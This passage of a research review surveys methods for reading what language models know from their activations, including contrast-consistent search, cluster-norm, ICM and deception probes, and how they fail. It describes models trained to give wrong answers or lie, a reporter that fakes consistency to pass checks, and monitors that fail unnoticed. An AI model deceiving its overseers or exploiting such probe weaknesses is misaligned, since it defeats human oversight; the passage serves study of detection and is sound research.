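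In the most demanding test, probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation where people can check only easy answers and the model is wrong on the hard ones. Each probe was scored by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one. The floor was 53%, from a probe trained on Bob's own answers, and the ceiling was 87%, from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's texts. The best transferred probe reached 79%, which closed 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling (calculated before rounding).

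The table gives the share of the gap that each of four methods recovered using contrast pairs. In the last column, the unsupervised methods were trained on all the data, including Bob's texts.

| Method | Alice to Bob, all difficulties | Alice's easy to Bob's hard | Everything to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (labels) | 89% | 75% | – |
| Difference between averages (labels) | 85% | 72% | – |
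| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on differences | 66% | 54% | 36% |

The result is encouraging for the general idea of reading knowledge from activations, because a linear probe could still read the right answer from them while the model was giving a wrong one. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's texts did almost as well on them as a probe did on Alice's.

The main attraction of a method without labels is that researchers can train it on questions nobody can label, but doing so here made CCS much worse. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA do not benefit directly from being unsupervised. A likely reason is that the right answer and the model's output are the same in Alice's texts but differ once Bob's are included. Both are then consistent, and nothing in either method favours the right answer.

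CCS and PCA had the advantage that, when trained on Alice's easy questions, they rarely switched to following the model's output in Bob's texts. Supervised probes sometimes did so in later layers, so their users have to choose the layer carefully. An unsupervised probe's performance on Alice's easy questions was a good predictor of its performance on Bob's hard ones, but these probes often did poorly even on the easy questions.

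Varied wording removed even this advantage in Mistral-7B, the one model for which the paper compares prompt styles. When each dataset used a mixture of at least ten phrasings instead of one, the share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero, and PCA's fell from 59% to 6%. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell from 87% to 83%. Putting the varied texts into a standard template that ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct raised CCS to 52% and PCA to 64%.

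### What a trained-in quirk can show

The quirky models show that a model can output one answer while another can be read from its activations, but not that the model believes the second answer. The researchers trained both characters into the model, and they call Alice's answers the model's knowledge because those answers are correct. Probes trained on Bob's answers also failed to switch to the model's output when the name changed to Alice, which suggests that Bob's errors have a separate, lasting representation. Someone who did not know the correct answers would then have two candidates for the model's belief and no obvious way to choose between them.

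Mallen and colleagues considered three hypotheses before the experiments. A model might represent a character's knowledge only when that character is present, so the truth could not be recovered while a dishonest character was speaking. It might represent every character's knowledge all the time. Or it might always represent the truth, or some typical character's view, and adjust its output to suit the context. The results count against the first hypothesis, at least for these models.

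Results from quirky models may not carry over to ordinary language models. Each quirky model had only two characters to keep track of, and its fine-tuning did not have to share capacity with large amounts of other knowledge. Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that a normal language model represents, in most contexts, what Jennifer Aniston knows. They also point out a more worrying case that their design leaves out. A model might never track the truth, but instead use a rule that gives right answers on every question people can check and wrong ones elsewhere. There would then be no honest "Alice" texts to train a probe on.

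### Beliefs that come with a role

The natural counterpart to Bob is a character whose views a model learned from its training text. Farquhar and colleagues tried to show CCS finding political views of this kind but failed, and they thought the probes had probably not found any robust direction. Their claim about simulated characters therefore has no direct support from CCS.

Probes trained with labels later provided better evidence. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained three types of probe on uncontroversial facts with no character in the prompt, then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. The probes remained accurate on ordinary facts in both roles, and only one type fell below 90%. On disputed claims about subjects like climate change and election fraud, their outputs changed with the role. For claims that liberals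 tend to endorse, one probe gave a median probability of 86% without a role and 98% in the liberal role. In the conservative role, the median fell well below 50% for all three types.

So a direction can track the truth on settled questions and a character's opinion on disputed ones. An accuracy test on settled questions would not reveal this, but people would want such a probe for questions more like the disputed ones.

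Conversations can have the same effect without any instruction to play a role. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed conversations to Gemma 3 in which a model came to claim consciousness or spiritual powers. By the end, their probe, which was trained on labelled data, rated wrong answers to questions on the conversation's topic as more factual than right ones, while its ratings of general science facts mostly stayed the same. When two copies of a model argued in the script about whether they were conscious, the probe's ratings swung back and forth with each change of speaker. A story clearly presented as science fiction had much less effect.

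Lampinen and colleagues also ran CCS 100 times and kept the 70 probes that were at least 90% accurate on general facts when there was no conversation in the context. After a long conversation, these probes often did worse than chance even on the general facts. CCS was less stable than the supervised probe, though both failed on the topic of the conversation.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black found more stability in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and tested false statements the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. On a scale that puts the average false statement at 0 and the average true one at 1, training Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers moved these statements up by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by them 14% of the time. A more thorough form of character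 training moved them up by 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time. The largest shift, 0.28, came from training on a narrow set of harmful examples that made the model misbehave generally, and it mainly affected false claims about historical atrocities.

Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the direction separating what a character would believe from what the character would reject was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The DeepMind team had asked for evidence that a model stores its own knowledge differently from a character's, and this result provides some. But Sturgeon and colleagues needed labels to find both directions, and they caution that their truth probe may track how plausible or likely a statement is instead of belief. Their results are also hard to reconcile with the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues saw. The difference may be partly due to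 subject matter, since a model's training data contains far more about the ether than about whether that particular model is conscious.

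## Do later versions of the method work better?

Several researchers have tried to fix contrast-consistent search (CCS). The original method often reaches high accuracy on ordinary datasets, so the same result from a later version does not show that the fix works. The original's failures suggest four harder checks.

| Check | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Add a random distractor to the prompts, and measure how well the probe predicts it as well as the right answer | The probe follows a prominent feature other than truth |
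| Compare the trained probe with a random probe | The accuracy owes little to the training |
| Train separate probes on several wordings of the same questions | The wording determines what the probe finds |
| Train on questions where most of the right answers are "Yes", or most are "No" | Normalisation removes truth together with the last word |

Farquhar and colleagues proposed the first check for evaluating future methods. The check should measure a probe's accuracy on the distractor separately, because a probe that gets 50% of the answers right may have learned either the distractor or nothing. The distractor should also be unrelated to the right answers, as Alice's random opinions were.

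### Normalising within clusters

Cluster-norm, a fix that Laurito and colleagues proposed in 2024, is designed to find groups like the "Banana" and "Shed" reviews automatically, so researchers don't need to know about the distractor in advance.

The method averages the two activations in each contrast pair and clusters these averages with a standard algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically. Within each cluster, it normalises the activations for the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately. It then runs CCS or PCA on differences as usual.

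The method averages the two texts of each pair before clustering so that the clusters don't form around truth. In the earlier notation, a is the proposed answer, b the random word and t the sentiment of the review, each with a value of 1 or −1. The distractor is the product ab and truth is the product at. The two texts have opposite values of a, so averaging them cancels a, ab and at but keeps b. The clusters can therefore form around the random word. Within the "Banana" cluster, ab equals a, so subtracting the two averages removes the distractor. Truth remains because the product at still varies from review to review.

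Laurito and colleagues tested this on the film reviews with planted distractors. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the right answer in Mistral-7B.

| Distractor | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster-norm | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | PCA on differences | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
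| Alice's stated opinion | PCA on differences | 68 | 69 | 85 |

In three of the four cases, cluster-norm closed between 59% and 72% of the gap to the supervised ceiling. These gains are real because Laurito and colleagues used ordinary normalisation on the test reviews, so the distractor was still present and the probe had to ignore it. Cluster-norm also helped on average across six models, though less with Alice's opinion than with random words. In one small model, Phi-2, it made the results with Alice's opinion worse.

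Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the average of a pair contains no information related to knowledge, and they say this seems to hold in practice. But the sentiment t is the same in both texts of a pair, so it remains in the average, as b does. If the clusters formed around sentiment, nearly all the "positive" texts in a cluster would be true or nearly all would be false, and normalisation would remove truth, as it does in an unbalanced dataset.

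Cluster-norm did not reduce sensitivity to wording. Laurito and colleagues repeated the "Professor Smith" test on CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements that includes common misconceptions. They chose it because they found many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, and their results on TruthfulQA varied too much to support a conclusion.

| Method | Default prompt | With instructions | With instructions and professor |
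|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| CCS with cluster-norm | 65 | 74 | 76 |
| PCA on differences | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| PCA with cluster-norm | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Supervised ceiling | 81 | 81 | 81 |

Laurito and colleagues explain that there was no distractor to remove here, and that the prompt changes the knowledge feature itself. The last row complicates this explanation, because a probe trained with labels did equally well with all three prompts. The right answers were therefore just as easy to read from the activations with the default prompt. They may only have been less prominent, which matters for a method that doesn't use labels. Either way, cluster-norm does not help separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates, and Laurito and colleagues do not claim that it does.

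### Paraphrases and optional labels

EleutherAI extended PCA on differences into VINC-S, which stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. Variance and negative covariance are the confidence and consistency terms already in PCA. VINC-S adds supervision and invariance, which is based on the idea that truth should not depend on how someone phrases a statement.

The invariance term uses several paraphrases of every statement and penalises a direction that scores them differently. Scores of 1, 1 and 1 for three paraphrases get no penalty. Scores of 2, −1 and 2 have the same average but are penalised because their variance is 2. The optional supervision term uses labelled examples and rewards directions along which the average true and false texts are far apart.

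Users choose a weight for each of the four terms. The best direction is an eigenvector they can calculate exactly, as in Schouten and Bloem's later method, so VINC-S needs no random starts.

Paraphrasing should help against distractors that change with the wording, such as whether a question starts with "What" or "Why", but it does not protect against properties that all paraphrases share. These include popular belief about a statement, and Alice's opinion if every version of the prompt includes it.

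On the quirky models, the best settings of VINC-S ranked true statements above false ones 64.8% of the time. A much simpler method, which takes the difference between the model's average activations on labelled true and false texts, did so 63.0% of the time. Even this small lead probably overstates the advantage of VINC-S, because its result was the best of many settings, while the simpler method had no settings to choose. EleutherAI thought that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful" and that labels helped somewhat, but no more than the confidence term.

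They called the experiments "largely unsuccessful" and reported no evidence that any method generalised predictably better. They had begun the work in spring 2023 and published it for transparency. They still think paraphrase invariance is worth another try on more capable models, which may be better at recognising that two sentences mean the same thing.

### Polarity-aware CCS

Researchers still use CCS, partly as a baseline for other methods. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements in model output, includes a CCS probe close to the original and uses labels only to decide which end of the probe's scale means "false".

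In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) use CCS to study whether a model's internal representations distinguish harmful claims from safe ones, and whether they do so consistently when a claim is negated. They state that they are not trying to make the probe more accurate.

Their data consist of matched statements, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No" after it, so a CCS probe gives four probabilities for every matched pair. One of their two new measures, the contradiction index, is

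p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No).

The index is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, and "No" 0.08 and 0.86, the index is 0.20. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.88 for "Yes" and 0.15 and 0.12 for "No", the index is 0.77. The other measure, polar consistency, compares the probability of accepting the safe statement with that of rejecting the harmful one. It is close to zero if the two match, and negative if the safe statement gets the higher probability with one ending and the harmful statement gets it with the other.

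As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the average contradiction index by 0.32, whereas the difference between negated and reworded pairs was only 0.07. They conclude that the measures reflect knowledge that the model really encodes.

The control does show that the probes respond to negation. They cannot rely only on the word "not", which occurs in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones. A probe that detected nothing else would be right about 53% of the time. But the two kinds of statement differ in many other ways. A probe that tracks whether a sentence insults someone would separate the leadership examples perfectly and also respond to "not". It would also score well on both new measures, because they test only consistency.

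A planted distractor with its own accuracy measure could have tested this explanation, but the main experiments don't include one. The comparison with "ttt" also uses only layers where the probe was at least 62.5% accurate. In the smaller models, 19% of the layers met this threshold, and selecting them requires labels.

### A stress test on more realistic data

The most thorough test so far is *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). It compares CCS with other methods for getting accurate answers to questions that people cannot label, using the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Roger, one of the co-authors, had introduced the random-probe baseline three years earlier.

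Some of these methods are forms of unsupervised elicitation, which steers a model towards correct answers without external labels. They include CCS, PCA on differences, and bootstrapped prompting, which puts the model's earlier answers into the prompt as worked examples, asks for new answers, and repeats. Bootstrapped prompting often produces labels about as accurate as those of Internal Coherence Maximization, a method from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) that searches for consistent labels and uses more compute.

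Easy-to-hard generalisation uses labels, but only for an easy task. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it unchanged to the harder datasets.

The comparison slightly favours CCS. All the probes used the layer where CCS had done best on ordinary maths problems, and finding that layer requires labels. The comparison also used correct answers to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale counted as "true", as the original evaluation did.

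### Features more prominent than truth

For the first challenge, Canavan and colleagues took school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and showed the model one right and one wrong solution to each. They included in the prompt a claim that the first solution was more correct than the second, and used the method to judge this claim. They then added one of three distractors at random: a mention of a professor whose answer agreed with one of the solutions, extra punctuation in one solution, or one solution written in the past or future tense.

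The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation, and within 2 points with the change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a stated opinion is the most salient of the three features, but they infer this from the drop in accuracy, so it only partly explains the results.

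Cluster-norm did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA when the distractor was the professor's opinion. This is a setback for cluster-norm because it had worked well with CCS on a very similar distractor, Alice's opinion. The difference may be because the same few words marked the distractor in every film review. In the maths problems, the professor names a different number in each prompt, and the distractor is whether that number matches the first solution or the second. A clustering algorithm may not find that relation in the activations.

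The other two datasets needed no planted features. One of them, LIAR, contains political statements that fact-checkers have rated, with a separate label for political leaning that is unrelated to accuracy. Every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, as they should. But most methods still sorted the statements by political leaning when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct.

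Low accuracy alone would prove little, because an 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned whether many of these statements are accurate. But the agreement with political leaning shows that the methods found the wrong feature. The easy-to-hard probe also found the wrong feature, even though its training statements were about numbers and had correct labels.

The test on Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites, used one prompt about whether a comment was toxic and another about whether it was sexually explicit. With either prompt, most methods picked up toxicity at least as much as sexual content. The task was to judge claims such as "This comment is sexually explicit", so a probe for truth should change its answers when the claim changes.

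### Unbalanced training sets

The second challenge was to train on examples that are mostly right or mostly wrong. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions to the maths problems in the training set from 0% to 100% and measured how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in a separate test set.

CCS and PCA did at least as well when trained only on incorrect solutions as when trained on a balanced set, but clearly worse when trained only on correct ones. In both cases, normalisation should have removed all variation along the direction of truth. Canavan and colleagues call the result for incorrect solutions surprising and do not explain it. Perhaps incorrect solutions differ in how obviously wrong they are, which would leave some of that variation in place.

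Their way of scoring also misses part of the problem. A probe's score for a question is θᵀ(φ⁺ − φ⁻) − θᵀ(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the two activations before normalisation and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the averages over the training set. The second term is the same for every question, so an unbalanced training set can shift all the scores by the same amount but cannot change their order unless it changes the direction θ. Deciding whether a particular solution is right also requires a threshold, and the shift would put the usual threshold of zero in the wrong place.

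The second dataset, Ctrl-Z, is closer to a real safety application. Each example is a sequence of ten computer commands from an AI agent, GPT-4o mini, which either does only its assigned task or also downloads and runs dummy malware. In practice, a monitor would see rare attacks among many harmless sequences, so Canavan and colleagues trained with 50%, 99% or 100% safe sequences.

When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, no unsupervised method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. Results were poor even with a balanced set, which Canavan and colleagues attribute to distracting features such as the length of the answer. Imbalance doesn't affect the easy-to-hard probe, because it never uses the unlabelled sequences. The probe reached 87% in the larger model but only 67% in the smaller one, where CCS with balanced training data reached 75%.

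All of these figures are harder to interpret because, in this dataset, 58% of the safe sequences and none of the malicious ones contain at least one command written by a weaker model. A probe that detects the weaker model's style could therefore classify many safe sequences correctly without detecting malware.

### Questions with no definite answer

For the third challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and the opinions middling scores to indicate uncertainty.

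They measured this with relative confidence, the share of the variation in all the scores that comes from differences among the maths scores. If G stands for the maths scores and P for the political ones, with averages μ_G and μ_P, it is

½Var(G) ÷ [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

Three invented cases show how it behaves.

| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
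| Half at 1, half at −1 | All at 0 | 100% |
| Half at 1, half at −1 | Half at 1, half at −1 | 50% |
| All near 1 (variance 0.1) | All near −1 (variance 0.1) | 5% |

In the 70-billion-parameter model, some methods ranked correct maths solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time. But no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%, so their confidence scores were roughly the same for political opinions as for arithmetic. A probe trained with labels, including a target of 0.5 for the opinions, did much better.

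The methods failed in different ways. CCS separated the maths from the politics, as the last row of the table shows. This is the same as the "Banana" problem, except that CCS picked up on the subject instead of the random word. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well but classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Canavan and colleagues concede that few real datasets would mix such different material, and that the contrast made it easy for some methods to sort the examples by source.

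### Ensembles and combined training

Canavan and colleagues also tested two ideas for making the methods more reliable. The first was to combine many probes, in the hope that truth is among the features they find even if it is not the most prominent one. They used 128 or 256 random probes, or the same number of PCA components. One version weighted the probes by consensus, adding them one at a time and reversing any that disagreed with the group so far on more than half of the examples.

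The second idea was to combine unsupervised elicitation with easy-to-hard generalisation. The simplest version trained a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions and on labels for the easy number comparisons. Another version used both ideas, weighting each probe in an ensemble by its performance on the number comparisons. A probe that ranks them correctly 90% of the time gets about 55 times the weight of one at 50%.

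This last version is close to Burns's 2022 proposal to find several truth-like features without labels and then use a little extra information to choose among them. The table shows how each method did on three of the datasets. The last column shows how often each method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one.

| Method | LIAR, asked about factual accuracy | Civil Comments, asked about sexual content | Ctrl-Z, trained on 99% or 100% safe sequences |
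|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Followed political leaning | Followed toxicity as much or more | 75% or less |
| PCA on differences | Followed political leaning | Followed toxicity as much or more | 75% or less |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Followed political leaning | Followed sexual content | 75% or less |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Followed political leaning | Followed toxicity as much or more | 67% (8B), 87% (70B) |
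| CCS with easy labels | Followed political leaning | Followed toxicity as much or more | 75% or less |
| Ensembles of random probes | Followed political leaning | Followed toxicity as much or more | 75% or less |
| Ensembles of PCA components | Followed factual accuracy | Followed toxicity as much or more | 75% or less |

The success of the PCA ensembles on LIAR gives some support to Burns's idea, because it means the less prominent components contained a useful signal for accuracy. But the same ensembles failed on Civil Comments, where only bootstrapped prompting followed the prompt. Rescaling the probes in an ensemble to keep those with the largest variance from dominating made results worse in the test with the professor's opinion.

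No method was reliable on all three challenges. The study leaves out several other approaches, including retraining the whole model and using more elaborate consistency rules. It also does not cover an AI that deliberately interferes with attempts to read its knowledge.

### Failures that nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues had labels for political leaning, toxicity and the right answers, so they could see which methods had failed. A method that needs no labels is most useful where people have none. If it fails there, it still produces confident answers, and people may not notice the failure until it causes serious harm. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a system for detecting AIs that break the law in ways people would not spot.

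Suppose such a system uses a CCS probe trained on logs of an AI's activity, and the probe has learned to detect long logs. If the violations that people know about are all in long logs, the probe will pass every test they can give it. It will still miss every violation in a short log, and the mistake won't show up in its loss either.

A fix for one weakness can also fail because of another. Canavan and colleagues suggest using a rough classifier, such as the model's own answers, to guess the labels in an unbalanced dataset and select a more balanced sample. But if the classifier follows political leaning or the length of the log, the new sample is balanced for the wrong feature.

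They recommend testing new methods on datasets that contain the difficulties of the intended use, as well as on standard benchmarks. They add that passing such tests would not guarantee safety, because real tasks may have problems that nobody has thought to include. The distractor check has the same limit, because it requires a label for the distractor and people can label only the distractors they know about.

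## How work on eliciting latent knowledge changed

A year before contrast-consistent search (CCS) appeared, Christiano and colleagues had considered using consistency to train an honest reporter and had found a counterexample. The DeepMind team's disappointing experience with CCS therefore led back to a view of the problem that had already been published. Other researchers went in several directions, only some of them because of the problems with CCS.

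### The warning in the original ELK report

The consistency check in the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is stricter than the one in CCS because it compares a reporter's answers across many situations, not just within one contrast pair. Suppose two break-ins at the SmartVault look almost the same on camera, but the thief's tampering is obvious in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is probably a human simulator, which outputs what a person would conclude from the footage. Christiano and colleagues hoped that giving consistent false answers across many randomly chosen situations would take more computation than answering honestly.

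Their counterexample is a reporter that plays the "look consistent game". It models the people who run the checks and gives whatever answers will pass. Christiano and colleagues suspected that a false but consistent set of answers always exists. If it didn't, people could work out the truth from consistency alone, but in practice they also rely on assumptions, such as that a simple theory which has worked so far will keep working. Finding a false set might also take little computation, because the amount needed depends mostly on how people reason, while honest translation takes more as the predictor becomes more complex. They called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought that some other consistency check might still favour honesty.

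Researchers also considered how closely a reporter depends on its predictor. An honest reporter translates one particular predictor's representation, so it should produce gibberish when attached to another predictor. A human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it would work with many predictors, and training could penalise it for that. But a human simulator could first check which predictor it is attached to and give nonsense answers for all the others. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe two proposals that address this by penalising any reporter that is easy to convert into one that works with many predictors. Obfuscation defeats these proposals too, because training could produce a human simulator too scrambled to convert easily.

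All of this concerns the worst case, in which a method has to work however training shapes the model. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. In the average case, a method only has to work on the kinds of models that training usually produces.

After their work on CCS, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues rated a full solution to ELK somewhere between "very very difficult" and "approximately impossible", and partial solutions as "hard but possible". They wrote that they had basically returned to their priors. They also did not count CCS as positive evidence for the average case, since its accuracy seemed to depend on the prompt and other incidental details of the set-up. They thought people can probably supply labels in many average-case situations, and that doing so would be a good place to start.

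They also proposed two minimum requirements for methods that aim only at the average case, neither of which CCS had met. Researchers should show that the features they find do not also match properties other than knowledge and are specific to the agent in question.

### Second thoughts about CCS

CCS had attracted many people to the subject. A commenter under the post by Farquhar and colleagues knew of dozens who had wanted to start research in this direction in the previous year or two.

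In early 2024, someone reviewing the original paper on a forum credited Burns with running the experiment when others were sceptical. The reviewer had expected the method to fail, but a simple probe had found something like truth on many simple datasets, which the reviewer took as a reason to try obvious methods on average-case ELK. The reviewer no longer thought CCS itself was promising, mainly because the contrast pairs seemed to account for its accuracy. Another commenter replied that people had dramatically overrated the results, partly because they misunderstood why the method worked. This commenter thought the ideas behind CCS were good but had received much of their attention because of a mistaken impression of the experiments.

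About a year later, another reviewer revisited Emmons's comparison of CCS with PCA. This reviewer had been drawn to CCS mainly by its loss function, which suggested that one could find a human concept inside a network by writing the concept's defining properties into a formula. The reviewer lost most of that hope because of Emmons's figures, but did not consider the idea refuted and was unsure how to interpret PCA's rewarding similar properties.

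These reviews are opinions, but they record why some people lost interest. Those people had hoped that the logical properties of truth would be enough to find what a model knows, and losing that hope mattered more to them than the modest accuracy figures.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns's next project still aimed to supervise models that know more than people, but it used labels again. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published it in December 2023 as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The DeepMind critique came out the same month, so it cannot have prompted the change, but Emmons's and Roger's criticisms were already several months old.

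In these experiments a weak model stands in for the human supervisor. The researchers train a strong model on the weak model's labels, mistakes included, and test whether the strong model copies the mistakes or answers from its own better knowledge. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 ended up performing at close to the level of GPT-3.5, which lies between the two. That result required an extra confidence term in the loss:

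L = (1 − α) × CE(p, weak label) + α × CE(p, own answer).

Here p is the strong model's probability for "Yes", and its "own answer" is p rounded to "Yes" or "No". CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the target. If the strong model answers "Yes" and the weak label is "No", the loss is −(1 − α) log(1 − p) − α log p, which is smallest at p = α. The model must therefore switch to "No" to minimize the loss when α = 0, but can keep answering "Yes" with a probability of 75% when α = 0.75.

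Like the confidence loss in CCS, this term rewards confident predictions regardless of which feature they are based on. A strong model that is confident about a distracting feature could therefore keep its errors too, though training on the weak labels discourages reliance on features that have little to do with those labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues pointed out the similarity between the two losses but did not include weak-to-strong methods in their stress test.

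### Internal Coherence Maximization

Of the later methods, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) responds most directly to the criticism of CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* takes up Farquhar and colleagues' point that many prominent features satisfy simple consistency rules. It adds a second requirement, mutual predictability, which means that the model should be able to predict each label easily from all the others. The team included Burns, as well as Roger and Marks, who had studied the limits of CCS.

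The example given for ICM has two pairs of opposing statements. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether hacking tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Exactly one statement in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labellings. A model that sees "True" next to the statement favouring honesty will give a higher probability to "True" for the one favouring correct code, so the labelling that favours both is the most predictable. Reversing all the labels would be equally logical but less predictable, because the model already associates the words "True" and "False" with their meanings. This gives ICM a way to identify which group is true, which the CCS loss lacks.

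The score for a set of labels D is U(D) = αP(D) − I(D), where P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given the other labelled examples, and I(D) is the number of contradictions. The researchers start with α = 50, which gives predictability much more weight than consistency. A contradiction between two labels lowers the score by 2 points, slightly less than if the probability of one label fell from 90% to 86%.

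Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up step by step:

1. It labels a few examples at random, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, or one that it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the two and prefers the one with the highest score.
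4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T).

The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on, so the search accepts a loss of 2 points about 82% of the time at the start and about 21% of the time after 1,000 steps. Accepting losses early helps it escape a bad set of labels. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels it has produced.

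The table shows percentage accuracy on three tasks: checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca).

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

On Alpaca, ICM did better than the given labels, which came from single human annotators. The comparison with CCS used CCS's best layer and better labelling, but CCS trains only a linear probe, whereas ICM retrains the language model. Without a supervised probe on the same activations, one cannot tell how much of the gap between ICM and CCS is due to the search for labels.

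The researchers found the results suspiciously good, so they repeated the experiments with the labels deleted from the data files, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and another model. They also gave the model labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. These worked much less well, so ICM's mistakes seem to fit the model's understanding of the task.

ICM did better than people at telling which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. People were right 60% of the time and ICM about 80%, as often as a model trained on correct labels. The team also used 5,000 pairs of replies labelled by ICM to train a reward model, which scores answers during further training, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat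 and safety but lower on maths and coding.

Logical consistency matters less here than it did in the argument for CCS. Removing the rule against contradictions lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, but on Alpaca it made the search almost always give every example the same label. The rule mainly excludes this useless solution, much as the consistency loss stops a CCS probe from labeling every text false.

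### Whether the objection about salience applies to ICM

Mutual predictability does not remove the problem of prominent features. In a test designed to be impossible, the researchers built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. They conclude that their method can only elicit concepts that are salient to the model.

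The opposite case, in which an unwanted concept is more salient than the wanted one, is more worrying. If half the reviews in a dataset end in "Banana" and half in "Shed", labels that follow the last word are perfectly predictable after a few examples. ICM has some protection because its prompt names the wanted property. But that protection was not enough for bootstrapped prompting, a related method that uses less compute, which sorted political statements by leaning in the stress test by Canavan and colleagues. They did not run ICM on those data, so it is unclear how far ICM shares the weakness.

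Theoretical work also attributes the success of such methods to the pretrained model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labelling as searches for the set of behaviours to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. Such a search succeeds if the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generated the data. Farquhar and colleagues had said much the same about any success of CCS.

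ICM also departs from the original aim of looking past a model's output, because it uses the probabilities that a model gives to the words "True" and "False". The researchers applied it to models trained only to predict text. It would not obviously help with a model that deliberately gives misleading labels.

### Deception probes

Most researchers who still examined activations for signs of honesty went back to using labelled data. Farquhar and colleagues had recommended this for average-case problems, but the approach did not result from the failure of CCS. Labelled probes for truth existed by early 2023, and other researchers had meanwhile compared models' activations when instructed to be honest with those when instructed to be untruthful.

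A probe published by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025 became the usual reference point. They gave a model the same true facts under instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, then fitted a logistic regression to tell the resulting activations apart. A response's score is the average of the probe's scores over its tokens. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites results in which the probe ranked deceptive and honest responses correctly between 96% and 99.9% of the time.

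Using such a ranking to flag deceptive responses proved less reliable. The original work reported that the probe caught 96% of deceptive responses in a set of role-play scenarios, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reran the experiment for *Did you lie?* and found that the published code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a response by its average score. When they calculated the threshold from the averages, the probe caught 73.2%.

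The institute's researchers then compared several detectors on models that lie because a prompt tells them to and on models that learned to lie in training. Some models in the second group assume the user is a woman and others assume a man, but they deny knowing the user's gender when asked. When translating "I went to the bakery" into French, they use the feminine or masculine form that matches their assumption. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified. Guessing would score 0.50 on this measure.

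| Detector | Lying on instruction | Lying learned in training |
|---|---|---|
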